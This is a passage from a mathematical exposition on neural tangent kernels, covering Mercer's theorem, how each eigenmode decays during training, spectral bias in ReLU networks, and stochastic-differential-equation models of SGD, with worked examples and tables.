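- The kernel is continuous, as well as symmetric and positive semidefinite.
- The support of ρ is all of X, meaning that every neighbourhood of every point has positive probability.

The series then converges uniformly to K(x,x'), so the same number of terms achieves a given accuracy at every pair of points.

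Mercer proved this in 1909 for an interval. Gheondea's proof of the general version uses the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of K. This space contains all linear combinations of the kernel functions K(·,x), together with their limits. Its inner product is chosen so that the inner product of g with K(·,x) is g(x). For any orthonormal basis (eᵢ) of the RKHS, the sum of eᵢ(x)eᵢ(y) converges pointwise to K(x,y). The functions √λᵢφᵢ with λᵢ > 0 form such a basis, so the partial sums of λᵢφᵢ(x)² increase to the continuous function K(x,x). By Dini's theorem, this convergence is uniform on a compact space, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends the uniform convergence to all pairs (x,y). Gheondea reports flaws in the proofs in three monographs. One leaves out the uniform convergence, and two leave out the pointwise convergence that Dini's theorem requires.

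The straight line shows why the support of ρ matters. Suppose ρ puts all its probability on x = 1. The only positive eigenvalue is K(1,1) = 2. To extend a mode to inputs outside the support, Rosasco and colleagues in effect use the eigenvalue equation itself:

φ(x) = (1/λ) ∫ K(x,x')φ(x') dρ(x')

Here it gives φ(x) = (1 + x)/2, so the expansion is (1 + x)(1 + x')/2. This agrees with the kernel 1 + xx' when either input is 1, but at x = x' = −1 it gives 0 instead of 2. The missing term, (1 − x)(1 − x')/2, comes from the function 1 − x, which is zero at x = 1, the only input that occurs. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces on manifolds* (2019) shows that in general, even if X is not compact, the expansion converges to the kernel at every point exactly when no nonzero function in the RKHS is zero with probability one.

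The kernel of a finite ReLU network generally fails the continuity condition. The slope of the ReLU function, max(0, z), jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit's weights also jumps as x crosses the boundary where the unit switches on. In the infinite-width limit, averaging over random weights smooths out these jumps.

Several extensions of Mercer's theorem cover cases like this. *An extension of Mercer theorem to vector-valued measurable kernels* (2011) requires the kernel to be only measurable, not continuous, and allows several outputs. *Sobolev-Mercer Expansions and Applications to Stochastic Processes* (2026) assumes differentiability instead, and shows that for a differentiable positive definite kernel, the derivatives of the series also converge uniformly.

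Guo and colleagues cite both theorems when they separate learnable modes from unlearnable directions. The spectral theorem is enough for that separation. Mercer's theorem is useful for finding the kernel's value, or the network's correction, at a particular input.

### Each mode decays at its own rate

Suppose now that the kernel stays fixed during training. Let cᵢ(t) = ⟨Δ, φᵢ⟩ be the coefficient of the residual along mode i at time t. Taking the inner product of the residual equation with φᵢ gives

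dcᵢ/dt = −⟨TΔ, φᵢ⟩ = −⟨Δ, Tφᵢ⟩ = −λᵢcᵢ

and therefore

cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0)e^(−λᵢt)

The modes do not interact. The residual's energy is the sum of cᵢ(0)²e^(−2λᵢt) over the modes with positive eigenvalues, plus the energy of its null-space component, which never changes.

With the target x² the straight line only ever used its constant mode. The target x + x² uses both, and from a start at zero the energy of the residual is

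‖Δ‖² = 4/45 + e^(−2t)/9 + e^(−2t/3)/3

At t = 3 the constant's share has fallen from 0.111 to 0.0003, while the slope's share has fallen only from 0.333 to 0.045.

Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the coefficient of mode i by 1 − ηλᵢ at every step, so every mode with a positive eigenvalue shrinks if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. A single step with η = 1/λᵢ removes mode i completely, which gradient flow cannot do in finite time.

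If the kernel changes during training, the residual equation still holds, but this solution does not. The eigenfunctions then change along with T, and the coefficient along any fixed function generally depends on the other coefficients.

Montúfar (2024), in *Spectral biases*, presents the exponential solution as an idealisation with infinite width and infinite data, and uses joint work with Bowman to bound how far real training departs from it. The bound covers smooth networks that start with zero output and train on a bounded target up to time S. If the width is of order S⁴/ε² and the number of samples of order S²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, then with high probability the squared distance between the actual and idealised residuals is at most t²ε at every time t up to S. For the part of the residual in the k leading modes, a smaller factor, at most 1/λₖ², replaces t². The idealisation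 is therefore most reliable early in training and for modes with large eigenvalues.

This distance is an average over the whole input distribution. Bowman (2023) concludes in his thesis, *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, that finite networks favour the leading modes across all possible inputs. Much of the earlier work had shown this only at the training inputs.

### Range, closure and the space between them

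Any function g in L²(ρ) splits into a sum Σcᵢφᵢ over the modes with positive eigenvalues and a remainder g₀ in the null space. When infinitely many eigenvalues are positive, how quickly the coefficients cᵢ fall relative to the eigenvalues also matters. This gives four sets of functions. The last column of the table assumes gradient flow with a fixed kernel.

| Set | Condition on g | Meaning for training |
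|---|---|---|
| Range of T | g₀ = 0 and Σcᵢ²/λᵢ² is finite | Changes in the output that are possible at a finite time |
| RKHS, the range of T^½ | g₀ = 0 and Σcᵢ²/λᵢ is finite | Changes that a parameter change of finite length can produce |
| Closure of the range | g₀ = 0 | Changes that training can approach in the limit |
| Null space | every cᵢ = 0 | Errors that training never reduces |

The range of T lies inside the RKHS, which lies inside the closure of that range. The operator T^½ has the same eigenfunctions as T, and its eigenvalues are the square roots of T's. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces and Mercer theorem* identifies the range of T^½ with the RKHS. Under the conditions of Mercer's theorem, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) gives the same description in terms of coefficients. It also notes that using a different input distribution with the same support changes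 the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues but not the RKHS.

The RKHS norm of a function is the distance the parameters must move to produce it. For φᵢ this distance is 1/√λᵢ, so the parameters must move farther to produce functions with smaller eigenvalues. For g = Σcᵢφᵢ, the squared distance is ‖g‖²_H = Σcᵢ²/λᵢ. A function in the closure but outside the RKHS would need an infinitely long parameter change.

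To see what training reaches in finite time, start from a residual with coefficients cᵢ. By time t, the output has changed by

Σᵢ (1 − e^(−λᵢt))cᵢφᵢ

Since 1 − e^(−λᵢt) is at most λᵢt, this change is always in the range of T. Conversely, every function in the range is the change at time t for some target. But the flow never fits the target exactly in finite time unless it started there, because e^(−λᵢt) never reaches zero. For any residual in the closure of the range, it can get within a given tolerance in finite time.

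The time needed depends on the target. For a residual in the RKHS, each term of the energy is cᵢ²/λᵢ multiplied by λᵢe^(−2λᵢt). The second factor is never more than 1/(2et), so

‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖Δ₀‖²_H/(2et)

where Δ₀ is the residual at the start. Montúfar states this 1/t rate, and notes that outside the RKHS the decay can be arbitrarily slow.

For such targets, Park and colleagues keep enough leading modes that the rest of the target is smaller than the tolerance ε, and then train for a time proportional to (1/λ)log(1/ε), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue they kept. This lets them prove that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network can learn any bounded target to a given accuracy, without assuming that the target lies in the RKHS. However, the required time, width and number of samples may be enormous.

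At finite rank, every sum in the table has finitely many terms, so the range, the RKHS and the closure are the same set, the tangent span. The only other set is the null space. Guo and colleagues remark that in lazy training the network converges to the projection of the target onto the range of the operator. This is right for a finite network, but at infinite width the projection has to be onto the closure, because the range itself may not contain a closest function to the target.

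### A network with infinitely many modes

A small example separates all these sets. Take a network on [0,1] with n hidden units, where unit j switches from 0 to 1 at x = j/n. Only the output weights θⱼ train, starting from zero:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ θⱼ · [1 if x ≥ j/n, otherwise 0]

The kernel K(x,x') is the fraction of units that are on at both inputs. As n grows, it approaches the smaller of x and x'. When x is uniform, the limiting operator has modes √2 sin(ωᵢx) and eigenvalues 1/ωᵢ², where ωᵢ = (i − ½)π. These infinitely many modes form a basis of L²(ρ), so the null space contains only the zero function.

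In this limit a function is in the RKHS if it is zero at x = 0 and its slope has finite energy. The range of T contains smoother functions, which must also have zero slope at x = 1. So the target x − x²/2 is in the range, the target x is in the RKHS but not in the range, and the constant 1 is only in the closure. Summing the exponentials gives the energy left at large t:

| Target | Energy at the start | Energy at large t | Share left at t = 100 |
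|---|---|---|---|
| x − x²/2 | 0.133 | about 0.075/t^(5/2) | 0.0006% |
| x | 0.333 | about 0.10/t^(3/2) | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1 | about 0.40/t^(1/2) | 4% |

The constant is learned so slowly because fitting it takes larger weights than fitting x. To fit x with n units, each weight has to be 1/√n, so the squared length of the weight vector is 1 for every n. The best fit to the constant sets θ₁ to √n and the other weights to zero, so the squared length is n.

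At x = 0 the infinitely wide network's output stays at zero, so its error there stays at 1 even as the average error goes to zero. This is consistent with mean-square convergence because a single point has probability zero.

With finitely many units, part of the constant function is in the null space. At inputs before the point where the first unit switches on, the output is always zero, which leaves an energy of 1/n that training cannot remove. For 100 units this floor is 0.01. The infinitely wide network has no floor, but it takes until about t = 1,600 to reach 0.01.

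## Learnable modes and their speeds

The network of switching units on [0,1] had sine waves as its modes, and its eigenvalues fell as the inverse square of the frequency. Wide ReLU networks behave similarly when their inputs cover a circle or a sphere evenly. For these networks we can write down every mode and its eigenvalue, and so predict how long training takes to learn each part of a target. All these predictions assume that the kernel stays fixed, as in lazy training.

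### Why the modes are waves

Suppose each input is a point on the unit circle, x = (cos φ, sin φ), with the angle φ uniform. The starting weights of a wide network have no preferred direction, so turning both inputs through the same angle leaves the NTK unchanged. The kernel then depends only on the difference between the two angles, K(x,x') = κ(φ − φ'), and differences of u and −u give the same value. Applying T to a cosine returns the same cosine multiplied by a number:

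(1/2π) ∫ κ(φ − ψ) cos kψ dψ = λₖ cos kφ, where λₖ = (1/2π) ∫ κ(u) cos ku du

Both integrals run once around the circle. To prove that cos kφ is a mode, we substitute u = φ − ψ and expand cos k(φ − u) into cos kφ cos ku + sin kφ sin ku. The second term integrates to zero because κ is even. The same steps work for sin kφ, so every frequency k ≥ 1 has two modes with the same eigenvalue.

On a sphere in d dimensions, spherical harmonics take the place of sines and cosines. The harmonic of degree 0 is the constant, those of degree 1 are the coordinates x₁, …, x_d and their linear combinations, and those of degree 2 include x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². By the Funk–Hecke theorem, the integral operator of any kernel that depends only on x·x' multiplies each spherical harmonic by a constant that depends only on its degree.

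The argument needs both a symmetric kernel and a uniform input distribution. A finite network's random weights slightly favour some directions, so its modes are only approximately waves. Kalvankar (2026) showed in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, for the kernel at the start of training, the error in this approximation is of order 1/√n at width n for a fixed set of low frequencies on the circle.

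### Four cosines on a circle

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

The output weights aⱼ are fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the first-layer weights wⱼ. The units have no bias (a trainable constant added to wⱼ·x).

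With the output weights fixed, only the first-layer term of the two-layer kernel remains. It equals x·x' times the fraction of units that are on at both inputs. Each unit is on over half the circle, so for two inputs an angle δ apart this fraction is (π − δ)/(2π), and

κ(δ) = cos δ · (π − δ)/(2π) for δ between 0 and π

Integrating this against cos ku gives the eigenvalues:

- λ₀ = 1/π², about 0.101
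- λ₁ = 1/8
- λₖ = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2
- λₖ = 0 for odd k ≥ 3

For k ≥ 1, the paper's values are twice as large because they are cosine coefficients rather than eigenvalues under the uniform probability distribution. The zeros come from a symmetry of the ReLU function.

Now train this network, starting from zero output, on the target

cos φ + cos 2φ + cos 3φ + cos 4φ

The four parts have equal energy, so only their eigenvalues make them disappear from the residual at different speeds. A part falls to 5% of its starting size when e^(−λt) = 0.05, or t = (ln 20)/λ, which is about 3/λ. This time is roughly 24 for cos φ, 53 for cos 2φ and 391 for cos 4φ. The cos 3φ part never shrinks. By t = 400 it is almost all that remains in the residual, and it holds a quarter of the target's energy.

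This network learns frequency 4 but not frequency 3, so it does not quite fit the common summary of such results, that networks learn low frequencies first. The constant function has the lowest frequency of all, yet it would take until about t = 30 to learn, longer than cos φ.

A trainable bias repairs both faults. Basri and colleagues add one by appending a 1 to each input and dividing the result by √2, which keeps its length at 1. The eigenvalues for odd k ≥ 3 become 1/(2π²k²). Kalvankar worked out the same problem with biases and both layers training, without dividing by √2. The times to reach 5% are then:

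| Part of the target | First layer, no bias | First layer, with bias | Both layers, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos φ | 24 | 26 | 9 |
| cos 2φ | 53 | 106 | 38 |
| cos 3φ | never | 532 | 266 |
| cos 4φ | 391 | 783 | 350 |

Frequencies 2 and 4 take longer with the bias only because the division by √2 halves the kernel. Without that division, the middle column would read 13, 53, 266 and 391. The output layer adds little, as a comparison of these times with the last column shows. It leaves the time for cos 3φ unchanged and shortens the time for cos 4φ by only a tenth.

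### Jumps, kinks and smooth units

The output layer adds so little because its derivative functions are smoother than the first layer's. A mode g of unit length has eigenvalue ‖J*g‖², the sum of its squared inner products with the functions ∂f/∂θᵢ. The derivative with respect to a first-layer weight jumps where the unit switches on, so its inner product with a wave of frequency k shrinks as 1/k, and the square shrinks as 1/k². The derivative with respect to an output weight is the ReLU unit itself, which has a kink but no jump. Its inner product shrinks as 1/k², so its contribution to the eigenvalue shrinks as 1/k⁴. On the circle, the output layer contributes 2/(π²(k² − 1)²) at even k.

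The same fourth power appears in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026), which studies ReLU units on [0,1] with fixed switching points. After n steps with learning rate ε, training has learned frequencies up to about (εn)^(1/4), so doubling the highest frequency takes 16 times as many steps.

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no jumps or kinks, the kernel's eigenvalues fall exponentially with frequency. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, say this makes high frequencies "prohibitively slow" to learn in the kernel regime.

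Ghosh and colleagues used this slowness to study conformal field theories, which describe, among other things, materials at a phase transition. A correlator in such a theory measures how fluctuations at different points are related. They trained small networks with smooth activations to satisfy a symmetry equation that every correlator obeys, and supplied the correlator's leading behaviour at one end of the interval and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, yet the trained networks matched known correlators to within a few percent, more closely than ReLU networks did.

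They argue that correlators are unusually smooth and that training settles on a smooth solution. In lazy training from zero output, gradient descent ends at the solution that requires the least parameter movement, and rough functions require a lot. The experiments used the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient descent, so they support the explanation without testing the fixed-kernel theory directly. Fitting polynomials with penalties on the rapidly varying terms, without a network, also worked in several cases. This suggests that the fits succeed mostly because of smoothness.

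### Spectral bias and the timing experiments

The tendency to learn low frequencies first is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) credits Rahaman and colleagues and, independently, Xu, Zhang and Xiao with discovering it in 2019. Rahaman's group trained deep ReLU networks on sums of sine waves. Kalvankar recounts that the networks learned the low-frequency parts earlier, even when the high-frequency parts had larger amplitudes. The group had an efficient formula for estimating a ReLU network's Fourier coefficients, and according to *Spectral methods* (2026), these coefficients came to match the target's in order from low to high frequency.

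Basri and colleagues turned this qualitative observation into a prediction. On the circle, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², so the learning time should grow as k². On the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, it should grow as k³. To test this, they trained networks on one wave at a time, using 1,001 points in most runs, and counted the passes through the data needed to cut the error to 5%. They then fitted a power of k to the times:

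| Network | Power on the circle (predicted 2) | Power on the sphere (predicted 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no bias, learnable frequencies only | 2.15 | 2.74 |
| Two layers, with bias | 1.94 | 2.87 |
| Five hidden layers | 1.94 | not reported |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2.11 | 3.13 |

Skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and combine it with the layer's output further on. The two-layer network without bias also behaved as predicted at odd frequencies of 3 and above. The error had not fallen significantly when Basri and colleagues stopped those runs, after 1,800 steps on the circle and 40,000 on the sphere.

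This agreement is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because the predicted times were multiplied by a constant chosen to fit the measurements. The supporting theorem does not guarantee the agreement, since it requires a width that grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of samples. That is about 10²¹ units for 1,001 points, while the two-layer networks on the circle had 4,000. The lowest frequencies also took slightly longer to learn than predicted.

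Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* that depth changes the kernel's spectrum at low frequencies. On the circle, the eigenvalues for both deep and shallow networks fall as k^(−2) when the frequency k is large, but those for deep networks fall more slowly when k is small. Deep networks should therefore learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5. The kernel of a depth-10 network was also not missing any odd frequencies, even though the network had no biases.

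*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) repeats the comparison between predicted and observed times, using a target whose frequencies have equal amplitude. It estimates the speed for a wave g of unit norm as ⟨g, Tg⟩, which is exact at the start of training but stays exact only if g is a mode. The paper studies networks that replace simulations of turbulent and other multiscale systems, where small details affect what happens later. It argues that larger models and more data will not remove the problem, because the resources needed to resolve every scale still grow as a power of the range of frequencies.

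The kernel's eigenvalues may not be the only cause of spectral bias. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes reports that modes are learned in the same order under quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to choose each step. For a model linear in its parameters, an ideal Newton step would fit every mode with a positive eigenvalue at once, however small the eigenvalue. L-BFGS only approximates such a step, so some of the ordering could remain, but gradient flow theory does not predict how much.

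*Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* argues that fixed-kernel analyses show that spectral bias exists and how severe it is, but give little guidance on how to change a finite-width network to reduce it.

### Uneven data

Real inputs are rarely uniform. In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues kept the circle and the two-layer network with biases but let the density p of the inputs vary. They assumed that p is constant within each of several arcs. On an arc, a mode g then satisfies approximately

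g'' = −(p/πλ) g

so it is a wave with local frequency √(p/(πλ)). A single mode therefore oscillates faster where data are dense and more slowly where they are sparse. At the uniform density, 1/(2π), the equation gives λ = 1/(2π²k²). This is the exact eigenvalue for odd k ≥ 3 and a close approximation for large even k.

On an arc of density p, a target wave of frequency k resembles the modes with λ near p/(πk²), so the time to learn it there is proportional to k²/p. Learning the whole wave takes as long as learning it on the slowest arc. Basri and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows as k² divided by the lowest density, up to logarithmic factors.

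In their experiment, three equal arcs had 3/7, 6/7 and 12/7 of the uniform density, a ratio of 1:2:4. Learning cos 3φ took a time of 532 with uniform data, so the rule gives times of about 1,240, 620 and 310 on the three arcs. The median speeds they measured for a trained two-layer network learning waves on each arc were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89.

For the sphere, Basri and colleagues conjectured, without proof, that the learning time grows as k³ divided by the lowest density. With density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 between two hemispheres, the measured speed ratios were 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. All three are lower than the conjecture predicts, and the gap widens as the density ratio increases. They attribute the gap to the sphere experiments' sensitivity to sampling, which is plausible but leaves the conjecture open.

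Uneven data density makes early stopping less reliable. People often stop training early, hoping the network has fit the smooth signal but not yet the noise. But by the time the network has learned a low-frequency wave in a sparse region, it may already have learned much higher-frequency oscillations in a dense one, including noise.

### Many input dimensions

On a sphere in d dimensions, the time to learn a harmonic of degree k grows roughly as k^d when d is fixed and k is large. But most data have many dimensions, and the targets of interest often have low degree. When k is fixed and d is large, the eigenvalue is of order d^(−k).

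A short counting argument shows why it can't be larger. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, use a two-layer ReLU network with extra features that record which units are on at the start of training. These remove the zeros at odd degrees, and the resulting kernel is exactly twice the one that Basri and colleagues obtained with a bias. It satisfies K(x,x) = 1, so its eigenvalues add up to 1. All harmonics of one degree have the same eigenvalue, so if there are M independent harmonics of that degree, it is at most 1/M. For large d, M is about d^k/k!. At d = 100 this gives:

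| Degree | Independent harmonics | Time to reach 5% is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 510,000 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 13 million |

Raising the learning rate speeds up learning only up to a limit of 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The number of steps needed to learn a mode is therefore of the order of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mode's own, as Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) point out in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. Here the largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant function and is about ¼, so the limit is about 8. Even at a learning rate near this limit, a harmonic of degree 4 takes more than 1.6 million steps. On the circle, where the limit is 16, the network without a bias would need only about 25 steps to learn cos 4φ at that learning rate.

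### When the data set the order

Data distributed uniformly on a sphere are the worst case in one respect, because they vary equally in every direction. In images and most other data, a few directions account for much of the variation, and the modes reflect this.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) proposes an approximate formula for the modes and eigenvalues of kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated in the same way. The approximate modes are Hermite polynomials in the coordinates along the data's principal axes, and these polynomials are orthogonal when the data are Gaussian. The eigenvalue of a mode of total degree ℓ is a kernel-dependent constant c_ℓ times one factor of γᵢ, the variance of the data along the ith axis, for each power of coordinate i. For example, a mode quadratic in the first coordinate has eigenvalue c₂γ₁²,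 and one linear in the second has eigenvalue c₁γ₂.

So a more complicated function can be learned faster than a simpler one. If γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.01, the quadratic mode is learned faster if c₂ is more than a hundredth of c₁. The formula closely matched computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on several real image datasets, but the proofs cover only Gaussian data, in a limit where the kernel varies slowly over the data. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) studies data whose variances fall as a power law. It treats a version of the formula as a conjecture because the exact eigenfunctions for such data are unknown.

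Gradient training usually still learns low frequencies first. According to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the leading modes of network kernels are generally smoother than the rest, even when they are not exact sines and cosines. This is common across kernels and datasets, but one can construct exceptions.

Combette and colleagues study networks with smooth activations, such as tanh and sine, in the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth. They initialize the weights at the critical variance, the only one that preserves, at any depth, information about how similar two inputs are. In this limit, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, that correlation stays close to the correlation between the inputs. The network then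 first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation in the dataset, whatever their frequency.

In their example, the original input is a single number z, and a first layer turns it into many features sin(wz + b) with random w and b. The frequencies w are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2s²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2s²)

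With μ = 0, this gives the familiar preference for low frequencies. With μ = 10 and s = 2, the fastest waves have a frequency of about 10, and the network learns them about 134,000 times as fast as a constant. The network after the first layer is the same in both cases, so the preference comes from the features.

### Slow modes and null directions

In that example the constant has a positive eigenvalue, so gradient flow would eventually learn it, but this would take longer than anyone would train. If a mode's eigenvalue λ is far below 1/t, training for time t removes only a fraction of about λt of the error along that mode. For λ = 1/(100t), that is about 1%. Such modes cannot be learned in practice, even though they are not in the null space.

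The boundary between fast and slow modes moves to higher frequencies as training continues. For the two-layer network on the circle with a bias, it lies near frequency k = √(t/(2π²)), which is about 7 at t = 1,000 and 225 at t = 1,000,000. Doubling the boundary frequency requires 4 times the training time for this network, and 16 times if only the output weights of ReLU units train. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the boundary grows only as the logarithm of t, so doubling it requires squaring the training time.

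The null space stays fixed as long as the kernel does, but a short run is not enough to tell whether a component lies in it or is just learned slowly. At t = 1,000, the network with a bias has removed only half a percent of a cos 100φ component, and the network without a bias has removed none of its cos 3φ component, so the two would look almost the same on a plot of the error. By t = 1,000,000, cos 100φ has fallen to 0.6% of its original size, while cos 3φ has not shrunk at all.

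Knowing the eigenvalues also makes it possible to speed up slow modes. Kalvankar tests a form of preconditioning that divides the correction along each low-frequency mode by its predicted eigenvalue, so the errors along these modes should all shrink at the same rate. This can't speed up a mode with eigenvalue 0, because there is no correction to rescale.

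## The stochastic gradient kernel: noise, momentum and adaptive steps

So far the parameters have followed gradient flow, which has no randomness and no step size. In practice, people train networks on random mini-batches, often with momentum or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. Guo and colleagues extended Domingos's formula to these methods. Their results help show whether noise, momentum or adaptive steps let training reach directions that gradient flow cannot.

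### From mini-batches to a stochastic differential equation

A mini-batch gradient is the full gradient plus a random error ξₖ whose average is zero. One SGD step is therefore

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ

Let Q(θ) be the P × P covariance matrix of this error. For a batch sampled with replacement, Q is 1/B times the covariance of the single-example gradients.

A run of length t = kη has t/η steps. Together, the gradient terms move the parameters by order t. Errors from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add, to a total of about (t/η) × η²Q = ηtQ. The noise therefore moves the parameters by order √(ηt).

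To get the same behaviour in continuous time, we use a Wiener process W, or Brownian motion. Its change over an interval of length t is Gaussian with variance t and independent of everything before. The result is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dZ_t = −∇L(Z_t)dt + √η Q(Z_t)^½ dW_t

Here Z_t approximates θₖ at time t = kη. Without the last term, the equation is gradient flow. Since Q is proportional to 1/B, the noise depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through η/B. This motivates the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

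Take a model with only an intercept, f = θ, and train it on x² with x uniform on [−1,1]. If each batch is one new input, SGD gives θₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₖ + ηxₖ². The noise variance is the variance of x², which is 4/45, so the SDE is

dZ = (1/3 − Z)dt + √(4η/45) dW

Starting from zero with η = 0.1, the average intercept at t = 1 is 0.217 under SGD and 0.211 under the SDE, a gap of 0.0064. With η = 0.01, the gap shrinks to 0.0006.

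### What weak approximation guarantees

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved that such gaps shrink in proportion to η under general conditions. Let g be any smooth function of the parameters that, along with its derivatives, grows no faster than a polynomial. For a fixed time T there is then a constant C, independent of η, such that

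|E[g(θₖ)] − E[g(Z_kη)]| ≤ Cη for every step k up to T/η

This is a weak approximation of order 1. Guo and colleagues take g to be the network's output at a fixed input x, so the SDE gives the average output over many runs, up to an error of order η.

The theorem does not pair individual SGD runs with paths of the SDE, because SGD's randomness comes from the choice of batches and the SDE's comes from W. A strong approximation would require the paths to stay close. At η = 0.1, the intercept in a single long SGD run fluctuates around 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.068, about ten times the gap between the two averages at t = 1.

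The constant C depends on T, g, the number of parameters and how fast the gradients can change. Li, Tai and E do not estimate it tightly, so we cannot use the theorem to work out how small η has to be for a particular network.

The SDE can be very inaccurate when steps are large. The intercept's long-run variance is 4η/(45(2 − η)) under SGD and 2η/45 under the SDE. These differ by 5% at η = 0.1. At η = 1, SGD sets the intercept to the most recent x², and the variance is twice the SDE's. Above η = 2, SGD diverges while the SDE still converges to a stationary distribution.

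The proof also needs a smooth network, which rules out ReLU. Guo and colleagues point out that a ReLU network is smooth within each region of parameter space where the same units stay on. But SGD may cross between these regions many times, and Guo and colleagues leave proving that case to future work.

### When the equation describes real training

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a computationally practical way to test the SDE at realistic learning rates. Simulating it directly requires computing full gradients and noise covariances at many tiny steps. Their method, SVAG, divides the learning rate by a number l and takes l times as many steps. Each step combines the gradients of two batches with the weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient stays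 the same, but the gradient covariance is l times as large. With l = 1 this is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it approaches the SDE for the original learning rate.

On image classification with standard settings, test accuracy did not change as l increased. Replacing the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance also made little difference, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 89% either way.

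They also showed that, for networks with normalisation layers, the SDE can hold only if the full gradient is smaller than the mini-batch noise once training has settled. Large learning rates can violate this condition. The intercept model shows the same pattern, since its long-run average squared gradient is η/(2 − η) times the noise variance, a ratio that rises from about 0.05 at η = 0.1 to 1 at η = 1. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites further work on deviations from the SDE when the learning rate is large relative to the batch size.

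Researchers also dispute whether mini-batch noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that one method used to argue for heavy tails can also classify Gaussian noise as heavy-tailed. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) treats the question as open.

Most of these tests measure accuracy, which gives little information about the kernel. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) is more relevant because it also compares the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of parameter gradients at a set of inputs. The simulated SDE matched SGD qualitatively, but the experimenters chose the noise level in each setting to make the training curves agree.

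*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns against deriving such equations naively and shows that SGD with a larger learning rate and batch size can lead to two different SDEs. *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) treats SDEs mainly as simplifications that build intuition. The formulas below can reasonably be read the same way. They identify the terms that noise and momentum add, but give reliable numbers only for small steps.

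### The kernel along a random path

The stochastic gradient kernel compares gradients along the process Z, possibly at two different times:

K_ts(x,x') = ⟨∇f(x,Z_t), ∇f(x',Z_s)⟩

When the two times are equal, we write the kernel as K_t. For any given parameters, K_t is the same gradient kernel as before. The sequence of kernels during training is random only because the parameters follow a random path.

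The ordinary chain rule does not apply to f(x,Z_t). Over a short time dt, the Wiener process moves by order √dt, so the square of its movement is of order dt and the second-order terms in a Taylor expansion do not disappear. Itô's lemma is the chain rule with those terms included:

df(x,Z_t) = −⟨∇f, ∇L⟩dt + √η⟨∇f, Q^½dW_t⟩ + (η/2)tr(Q∇²f)dt

The right-hand side is evaluated at Z_t. ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f(x,Z_t) with respect to the parameters, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

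Writing ∇L as an average over training examples turns the first term into kernel values, just as in Domingos's formula. The noise term averages to zero, because the next change in W is independent of the current Z_t. The last term, which comes from the curvature of the network's output, is of order η. That is the same order as the weak approximation error, so Guo and colleagues put both into one remainder:

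E[f(x,θₖ)] = f(x,θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ E[∫₀^(kη) K_t(x,xₙ)ℓ'ₙ(t) dt] + O(η)

A more accurate formula would keep the curvature term and use the second-order SDE of Li, Tai and E, whose drift is −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²). The added drift produces the finite-step correction for full-batch gradient descent and, together with the curvature term, reduces the error to order η².

Noise averages out of the output but still raises the average loss. For the intercept model at η = 0.1, the average intercept converges to 1/3, while the average residual energy settles about 5% above 4/45.

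### Whether noise opens new directions

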